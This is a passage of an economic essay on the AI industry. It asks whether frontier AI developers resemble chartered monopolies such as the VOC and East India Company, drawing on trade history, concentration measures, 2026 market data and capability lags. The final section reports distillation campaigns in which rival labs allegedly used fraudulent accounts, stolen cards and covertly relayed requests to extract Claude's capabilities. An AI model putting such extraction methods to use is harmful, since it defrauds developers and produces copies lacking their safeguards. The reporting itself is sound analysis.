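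Among the VOC's goods, only the four fine spices (nutmeg, mace, cloves and cinnamon) kept extremely high mark-ups. According to a University of Warwick account of the company's order lists, the VOC had become the world's only buyer of these spices but still competed with the English for pepper. Mark-ups overstate profit, because the company also had to pay for ships and garrisons. Still, the difference between goods traded under the same charter suggests that market power depended on controlling the source of supply and on buyers having no alternative.

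The VOC's charter gave it no authority over growers in the Banda Islands, then the source of the world's nutmeg and mace, so they could sell to other merchants. The company first sought contracts that obliged growers to sell only to it. In 1621 it used its military power to create a monopoly by conquering the islands. De Zwart and Flynn write that the company killed almost the entire native population in its attempt to monopolise production, and *The East Indies*, an encyclopedia article, likewise attributes the spice monopoly to "bloody conquest".

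A defender of the first premise could reply that the charters also authorised the companies to use force. Irwin notes that the VOC, unlike the English company, had the power to make treaties, acquire land and build forts, although Marcuzzi and Terzi say the English company had similar powers from 1600. But permission to use force is separate from an exclusive right to trade, since a state could let a company build forts without shutting out other merchants, or close a trade without allowing any forts. The two grants may have reinforced each other, because a company has less reason to pay for a fort if other merchants from its own country can use its protection for free.

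Control of the spices did not keep the VOC strong. European demand for them hardly grew and sometimes fell. *The East Indies* describes 1600 to 1680 as the company's monopolistic phase and 1680 to 1740 as its competitive phase. The VOC's share of Cape shipping peaked in the 1710s, during the competitive phase, when it relied more on goods that others also sold. The company was effectively bankrupt by the time the Dutch state took it over in 1795.

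### The taxes of Bengal

The tax rights the English company won in 1765 covered Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, as Cartwright notes in *East India Company*. Tax income was far better protected from competition than trading profits. A private merchant who brought cheaper cloth to Calcutta could take the company's customers, but a farmer in Bengal could not choose to pay tax to someone else.

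Tax revenue helped to pay for a much larger army. Cartwright puts the company's troops in Bengal at 6,680 in 1763 and 129,473 in 1823, ten years after its monopoly of trade with India had ended. Under an agreement with the British government, the company paid for the army in Asia. The company's wars were the main reason it ran short of money in the early 1770s and needed a government loan of £1.4 million. Tax revenue allowed the company to keep an army that would have been very hard to finance from trade, though it did not make the company financially secure.

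By the 1790s the monopoly had become partly a way to move tax revenue. Bogart reports that Henry Dundas, who negotiated the 1793 renewal for the government, was open to freer exports from Britain but wanted the company to remain the only importer. Dundas thought this was the best way to bring the surplus from Indian taxes to England, since the company could spend it on Indian goods and sell them in London.

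The company lost its last trading monopoly, over China, in 1833 and governed India for another twenty-five years. Its forces fought two wars against the Sikhs in the 1840s, and it later added the Punjab and lower Burma to its territory. By 1857 it employed about 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 Indian ones. Its rule survived commercial competition and ended after many of the Indian soldiers rebelled that year and the crown took over its possessions.

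A good objection to using these years as evidence is that acts of Parliament in 1773 and 1784 had increased the government's control over the company, which Cartwright describes by then as a branch of the British state. On this view, the power that survived the loss of the monopolies was largely that of the state, which used the company to govern. This weakens the case that the company was an independent power after 1833, but it doesn't show that the trading monopoly did more to keep the company in place. The company had also acquired Bengal before either act.

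A defender of the first premise can still argue that protected profits paid for the beginnings of the empire. The company had no large tax revenue before 1765, so trade and borrowing had to support its early posts, including Madras from 1639 and Calcutta from 1690, and its ships, which typically carried between 30 and 36 cannon. Bogart records that the company earned large profits in the 1670s and its share price rose from about £80 in 1672 to £365 in 1681. Irwin's estimate that perfect competition would have removed the profit from pepper and Smith's point that merchants need some reward for opening a costly and dangerous trade both support this argument.

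This reply is persuasive as far as it goes, though it is hard to know how much the company would have earned if other English merchants could have competed. But it doesn't explain why the English company succeeded where others failed. The French company also had privileges at home, a well-trained army and Indian allies, and Madras twice passed from British to French control. Yet it did not come to rule India, and the French state took it over in 1769. The English company had help that didn't come from its trading profits. The Royal Navy controlled much of the Indian Ocean, and the company paid British army regiments to fight for it. It got Bombay from Charles II, who had received it from Portugal when he married.

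### The African trade after 1698

The Royal African Company shows what could happen when a company lost its monopoly before it had another source of income. The act of 1698 that opened the African trade set the duty at 10% and ran for thirteen years. After it expired in 1712, the trade was open without the duty. According to figures from the historian William Pettigrew, reproduced in Schools History's *Lifting of the Royal African Company monopoly*, English slave traders made 37 voyages in 1686, when the monopoly came closest to being enforceable, and 120 in 1730. Over the same period, the company's share of the market fell from 86% to 1%.

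Many planters in the Caribbean had wanted this change. According to Prairie View A&M University's *Great Britain and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, so many enslaved people died harvesting sugar cane that planters constantly demanded more, and the company could not meet the demand. By the same account, the British trade averaged more than 20,000 enslaved people a year after the opening.

The end of the monopoly was not the only reason for the growth. Other countries' slave traders were expanding too, and demand was rising across the Americas. De Zwart and Flynn estimate that almost 2 million enslaved Africans landed there in the seventeenth century and 6.5 million in the eighteenth. Pettigrew also compares only two years, and the company was unusually well protected in the first. Even so, independent merchants carried out nearly all of the much larger trade of 1730, and it is hard to believe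 the company would have expanded as much by itself.

Standard economics gives a reason to expect such growth. A monopolist raises its price by selling less, and new competitors usually increase the amount sold. In Irwin's model, perfect competition would have doubled the quantity of pepper compared with a cartel and cut the price by more than half. Most people would count more and cheaper pepper as a gain. In the slave trade, however, the buyers were planters, and a larger trade meant that more people lost their freedom or their lives.

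The independent traders claimed a natural right as Britons to trade freely in enslaved people, according to UNC Press' *Britons assert a natural-born right to trade in enslaved Africans*, a summary of Pettigrew's book on the company. Pettigrew argues that this appeal to freedom helped the slave trade to grow. The traders also worked together politically well enough to stop the company from getting Parliament to recognise its monopoly. They competed for customers, but they shared an interest in keeping the trade open and had no commercial reason to shrink it.

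### How much of the first premise survives

The Royal African Company lost almost its entire market after it lost its monopoly, while the East India Company kept conquering territory after losing its own. By 1813 the East India Company could tax millions of people, and the African Company had never had a comparable source of income. A monopoly therefore mattered to a company as long as it depended on trade. Once it had an income that competing merchants could not take, it could lose the monopoly and keep much of its power.

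Monopoly partly explains the companies' rise. Closed trade probably increased the early profits that paid for ships and forts, and it gave investors a reason to accept the risks. But monopoly was not sufficient, since the French and African companies had exclusive rights and did not gain an empire. It was also not necessary for keeping power, since the East India Company continued to rule without a monopoly after 1833. It is uncertain whether the English company could have grown strong enough to conquer Bengal in an open trade, and this is the strongest point in the objection to comparing it with AI developers.

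Competition among AI developers would therefore weaken the comparison mainly if it kept their profits low from the start. A developer that earned high profits for only a few years might still use them to acquire something its competitors could not take away, as the East India Company did in Bengal.

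## How much competition there is at the AI frontier

The second premise of the objection is that no AI developer has an exclusive right and that several compete. It is true that none has an exclusive right, but whether several compete depends on which products count as rivals and how much weight to give market shares relative to prices, customer switching and new entrants.

### How economists measure competition

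Measuring competition starts with defining the market, which is the group of products that customers treat as substitutes. Competition authorities often imagine that one firm controls the whole group and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too small. Suppose a bank pays for Anthropic's best model. Open-weight models belong in the market if the bank would switch to a cheap one after a 5% rise, but the market is much smaller if the bank would consider only OpenAI's best model.

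The usual measure of concentration within a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines it as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, it is

*40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.*

A complete monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

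The department calls a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 until 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that the Trump administration kept the new guidelines. The threshold helps officials decide which mergers to suspect, and a market can legally exceed it. A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000, the minimum for five sellers, so any market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated. Goldstein and Salib count three developers at the frontier, "maybe three and a half". If the frontier is a market of its own, it is therefore highly concentrated whatever the developers' exact shares.

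A high score does not show that sellers have much market power. To judge that, economists look at what happens to prices, how easily customers can leave and whether new firms can enter.

### Business customers

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that Anthropic's updated prospectus gives $16.96 billion for the same quarter. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The overstatement could be large, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3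 billion in revenue* (2026).

Google's revenue from AI models is hard to separate from its revenue from search, cloud and office products, so revenue figures do not give a full set of market shares. If the two reported figures are taken as they stand, all other developers together would have needed about $19 billion of revenue in the quarter, spread over many small firms, to bring the index below 1,800. If one large firm had earned most of that revenue, the index would have been higher.

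Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, compiles a monthly index of which AI developers American businesses pay. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment during the month, however small. The figures below come from *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) for January, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026) for April, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) for August, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) for October.

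| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Google stood at 4.5% in January. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, reached 6.3% in October.

A business can pay several developers, so these percentages are not market shares. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, about half of those buying any AI, paid both. In January the overlap was 16%, and a year earlier it was 8%. Kharazian thought firms might want different models for different teams, or might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. The overlap has grown so far, which fits the first explanation better.

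Ramp's spending data give a firmer estimate of concentration. Developers charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In October, four lines of models accounted for 69.5% of spending: Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra. Even if the two companies had split that money evenly and thousands of tiny sellers had shared the rest, the index would have been about 2,400. The true figure must be higher, since both companies also sell cheaper models. The market is therefore highly concentrated, at least among Ramp's customers, even when every cheaper model is included.

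The buyers are concentrated too. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Nolan reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Buyers that large can bargain, or move enough work elsewhere to noticeably reduce a developer's revenue.

### Open models, chat and coding

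Counting tokens instead of money gives a very different ranking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer chooses. On OpenRouter, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dominates. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek took first place by number of requests on August 3, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

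But OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen a service designed for switching between models, and many of them want the cheapest one. Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that buy AI use such routing platforms, and some of those use them to reach closed models. Cheap models also account for a larger share of tokens than of spending. If an open model costs a tenth as much per token as a closed one and processes five times as many tokens, it brings in half as much revenue.

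Businesses spend most of their AI money on coding. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The main products are coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, and the leaders' products have close substitutes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (August 2026), concludes that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Mozilla reports scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work.

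The gap is wider in professional work such as drafting reports, where Anthropic's Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With that lead, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Businesses may pay a good deal for this difference when they need the better answer every time, but perhaps not for answering routine customer queries.

OpenAI, a different company, leads in consumer chat. 孙 reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026 and nearly 100 million paying ones in the third quarter. Consumers brought in about half of OpenAI's revenue. User counts don't show market share unless rivals count their users in the same way, and many people use more than one chatbot. Price is also a poor guide to market power here because most users pay nothing. A company with a dominant chatbot could exploit its position by showing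 more advertisements or offering free users a weaker model. By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising business was less than 200 days old and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

### Falling prices

Goldstein and Salib argue that today's AI market is "highly competitive", and a large part of their direct evidence is falling prices. Their main example is OpenAI's o3, which they describe as the company's best public model in January 2025, priced at $10 per million input tokens. GPT-5, a better model, came out in August at $1.25, which they call an eightfold fall in about eight months.

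The dates and the prices in between don't quite support that. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released the full model only in April 2025. In June it cut o3's price from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output tokens, the text that the model writes. GPT-5, released in August, cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output. So the fall from $10 took about four months, and most of it was a cut to the price of an existing model. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 in August paid less for input but more for output, which is often the larger part of the bill for models that reason at length.

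Prices have continued to fall. Ramp calculates that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. In November Kharazian reported a further fall of 21% in a month. Part of the decline comes from customers choosing cheaper models, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described in August. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% that month to 45% when Ramp wrote. If frontier tokens cost $2 per million and others 50 cents throughout, that change alone would lower the average price by 9%.

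Falling prices are not enough to show that competition in AI is strong. AI models have become much cheaper to run, and even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. In the simplest textbook case, where the demand curve is a straight line, it passes on half of the saving.

The timing of the cuts is better evidence. OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80% in late July 2026, within three days of the Chinese company Moonshot releasing Kimi K3, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Ramp's earlier article, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, had attributed the lack of broad price cuts to the fact that Chinese models had not visibly reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's business adoption. By September both companies had announced several cuts. On September 30 OpenAI also undercut its own four-week-old GPT-6 Astra by releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched it on a software engineering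 test at about a fifth of the cost per task. A firm with no serious rival would have little reason to replace its best product so quickly.

Some evidence points the other way. 许 cites an index of what customers actually pay, which in the autumn stood at $0.83 for Anthropic's tokens and $0.45 for OpenAI's. Anthropic had more business customers even though its customers paid nearly twice as much. This may be because its models are better or because its customers buy more of the expensive ones, but it also means that many buyers do not treat the two companies' tokens as interchangeable. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. If some of the cheapest sellers have been charging less than their costs, part of the pressure on the leaders will not last.

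Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is earning the profits a secure monopolist would expect, either. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 19% in the second quarter, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives 11% for the third. However, a firm may accept losses to win a position it hopes to exploit later, so low profits today are weak evidence about what it could charge after its rivals gave up.

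### Changing leaders and new entrants

The lead in AI has changed hands often. Goldstein and Salib say that over two or three years OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI all had a plausible claim to the world's best model. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google's researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company had more money and computers than any start-up.

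Anthropic's rise among business customers is the clearest case of successful entry. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) traces it from under 1% of Ramp's businesses in mid-2023 to the lead in April 2026. Adoption of OpenAI also grew slightly over the year to April, so most of Anthropic's gain came from businesses new to AI or adding a second supplier. Entry is easier in a market growing this fast than in one where each new customer must come from a rival.

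SpaceXAI may be the next major competitor. Its adoption rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. But its parent company was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI also grew with investment from established technology firms. Goldstein and Salib answer that these investors do not own the start-ups outright and often quarrel with them. That is a fair reply to the claim that Google or Microsoft secretly controls the market, but it does not show that a firm without such backers could reach the frontier.

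The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think that a handful of firms is already too few. Goldstein and Salib report that the two want the government to act now, for instance by regulating prices, funding public alternatives or imposing democratic governance, because waiting would let the harm build up and leave regulators facing a monopolist strong enough to resist. Goldstein and Salib object that this work came before DeepSeek's cheap open models, which changed what customers could choose from. The price cuts of 2026 support this objection, but they do little to answer Narechania and Sitaraman's worry about resistance to regulation, which doesn't depend on high prices.

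Cloutier and colleagues describe the market in August 2026 as an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that open models had begun to challenge. They cite Fireworks, a company that mainly runs open models for customers. It was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's interface for software developers at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative size a little, because OpenAI's volume had five months to grow. Their description matches the spending data well, since two companies still collect most of the money and the threat to their margins comes largely from sellers that earn far less.

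### Why a few firms can compete hard

How much a small number of sellers matters depends on how they compete. In the standard model in which firms sell the same product and each decides how much to supply, the average gap between price *p* and the cost *c* of one more unit is

*(p − c) / p = HHI / (10,000 × e),*

where *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an index of 3,000 and *e* equal to 2, the gap is 15% of the price. Irwin's account of the pepper trade started from a model of this type.

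If firms instead set prices, sell identical products and can serve every customer, two of them are enough to push the price down to cost. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other until no profit is left, so the price doesn't depend on the index.

AI developers are somewhere between these cases. They can change their announced prices overnight, and businesses can respond quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools "minimal". That makes the market more like the second model. But the products are not identical, and a developer that is short of chips cannot serve all the customers a lower price would attract. VentureBeat listed limited computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead. It is also harder for a business to move to an open model it runs itself than to change suppliers. In Mozilla's survey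 of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

The second premise is therefore correct about the law and about rivalry for customers, but the top of the market is an oligopoly, dominated by a few large sellers. For a business choosing a coding tool in late 2026, this level of competition has been enough to bring lower prices and better models. The objection to the comparison with chartered companies needs more competition than that, because it is about power as well as prices.

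Firms that compete for customers can still want the same things from a government, such as lighter regulation or cheaper electricity. Lobbying for these is easier when there are few firms. Suppose a campaign costs $50 million and would bring an industry $300 million. A firm with 40% of the market would gain $120 million, so it could justify paying for the whole campaign itself. If a hundred equal firms shared the market, each would gain $3 million and would rather let the others pay. Firms competing on price can still afford to lobby as long as investors keep providing money. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

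## How quickly AI capabilities spread to rivals

Some of the pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices in 2026 came from companies that had matched the leaders' earlier models. The objection's third premise is that this will continue because developers can soon match one another's capabilities. Whether that premise holds depends on how capabilities spread between developers and whether the leaders can slow the spread.

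### Methods, people and training environments

Developers publish some of what they know. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and DeepSeek has published techniques for getting more out of limited computing power. A new model also shows that something is possible, which gives competitors a reason to invest in it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own within months, some with much less computing power. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

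Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch mentions moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but notes that people also move the other way. The leaders can outbid most followers for staff. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Capabilities also spread, less visibly, through the market for training environments. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with tests that show whether the model's changes work. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reports that the leading American developers pay huge sums for new environments, and that followers,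 often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

Open-weight release spreads a capability furthest. A company that could never train a model can download one and adapt it if it has the computing power to run it. The developer can't take the model back. An August 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

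### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce the same text. In the strict form of the technique, the weaker model also learns the probability that the stronger one gave to each possible next word, but a rival usually sees only the finished text. That text is still valuable because it can include the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

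Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that, if a strong model already exists, distillation beats ordinary training on text up to a certain amount of computing. That amount rises with the size of the model being trained. A follower has this advantage whenever another company has already paid for the stronger model.

DeepSeek's copies of its own R1 model give some idea of which abilities carry over to a copy. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. According to Epoch, a copy with 32 billion scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where guessing would give 25%. Researchers who trained earlier models to imitate ChatGPT similarly found that the copies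 reproduced its style much better than its factual accuracy.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Followers need roughly a tenfold saving to keep up, because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined.

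### The fast-follower argument

Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep up indefinitely. One reason is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. They rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch that it halves every eight months. If reaching some level costs *C* today, then after *t* months it costs

*C × (1/2)^(t/8).*

A capability that costs $1 billion today would therefore cost $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened to railways if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. A few years after one company built a line, a rival could have built another for a small fraction of the price and competed on fares.

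They also argue that ability rises slowly with computing power, following a power law. Suppose performance on some scale grows with the tenth root of the computing used in training. Doubling performance would then take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computing, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would still reach 79% of the leader's performance. The tenth root is only an illustration, but any small exponent allows a developer with much less computing to get close.

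Their main example is GPT-4, which cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in December 2024, a gap of 21 months rather than the year Goldstein and Salib give. The halving rule predicts a roughly sixfold fall over that time, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about six times as much computing as V3. Since V3 was the better model, the computing needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen further.

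The rest of the twentyfold difference in dollars comes from cheaper computing or from what the two figures leave out. The $5 million covers V3's final training run but not the research that led to it. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

The example is good evidence that old capabilities become cheap, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim that a model as good as the world's best is cheap to train six months later. The halving rule reduces a $1 billion bill only to about $707 million after four months and $595 million after six. Falling costs also help the leader. If a leader and a follower both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in computing power is still tenfold. Followers that stay only a few months behind must be benefiting from distillation, second-hand environments, very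 good engineering, or the fact that extra computing power improves models slowly.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the capability lag compare the best open-weight model with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch has published several. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, examines the lag in hacking. The most recent figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026).

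| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models on AISI's own hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The best open-weight model on a set of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
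| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model on that day | 93 days |

Epoch AI's two general figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. For the first, Epoch drew one line for the best closed model over time and another for the best open-weight model, then measured the horizontal distance in time between them, which averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). There was no gap at one point in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. For the second figure, Epoch took each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and calculated how far back it had to go to find a leading closed model no better than that day's best open-weight model.

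Both calculations allow for error in the scores, which shortens the estimated lag. In the 2026 version, Epoch reran the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points fits the longer figure better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

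Raschka also compares scores directly, but only for one model on one day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. A lag measured soon after a strong release is therefore shorter than an average over many months. If no better open model appeared for 90 days after K3.1 Pro, the lag would average 109 days over that period.

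Raschka's figures for other releases range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1. All of these figures are retrospective. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 stood at 368 by December 3, and no one knows how long an open model will take to match it.

The estimated lags in hacking are mostly longer, partly because the tests are harder to prepare for. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. It also tested them on simulated networks, including one where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Still, small differences in reliability would produce a longer lag on long tasks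 than on short ones. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps in a row, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 13% chance.

For its October figure, Epoch AI looked at GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Its method, explained in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. By this measure, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April 2026. A jump like that lengthens the lag until someone matches it, and AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would do so.

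These measurements do not clearly show whether followers are catching up or falling further behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the two estimates cover different periods and use slightly different rules. A third measure of hacking ability, from Lyptus Research, rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, it put open models 5.7 months behind.

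### Why the true lag may be longer

Once a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on them or on very similar ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. One comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Part of that difference may be spurious, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

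A single benchmark can be especially misleading, because it can make the lag seem to have disappeared. On Epoch's fifteen or so benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was at least six months behind. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the same model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

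In *GLM-5.3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Z.ai's scores are real. But he thinks the company cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, since good results raise its share price, and that the GLM-5.3 model is probably good at a narrower range of things. He thinks the largest reason for the short lag is that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it at once. The releases are three months apart, but the follower finished six months after the leader. Models that the leaders never release would make the difference larger.

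Measurements of open-weight models also depend on companies continuing to publish weights, and several have changed their policies on doing so. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026 Meta was offering its new Muse Spark model only through its own service, though it said it would eventually make later models open. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success, while Epoch saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and held back the weights until its safety checks were finished.

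If open releases stopped, ordinary businesses would lose their cheap alternative, but developers could still learn from each other. Epoch AI compared Chinese models with American ones, whether or not their weights were public, and found that the Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Without open weights, capabilities might spread among a few large developers and reach everyone else on those developers' terms.

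### The leaders' campaign against distillation

Leading developers can try to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to competitors using the method to get capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently, and warned that the copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards against misuse.

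By September Anthropic was accusing seven China-based companies of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions 151 million exchanges in a single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The alleged methods included using stolen credit cards and secretly passing customers' requests on to Claude. Some companies bought records of other people's conversations from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that these purchases will be hard to stop, even if direct attacks are not.

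The US government took Anthropic's side. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They recommended defences for American developers. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

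Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped the followers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI industry. Lambert thinks it isn't the major factor. Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's gains entirely to further training of the model behind GLM-5.2, with more environments and computing power. Lambert argues that nobody can distill an environment or the systems for running it at scale. He also wonders why American developers asked the government for help before blocking a known way of extracting their models' reasoning.

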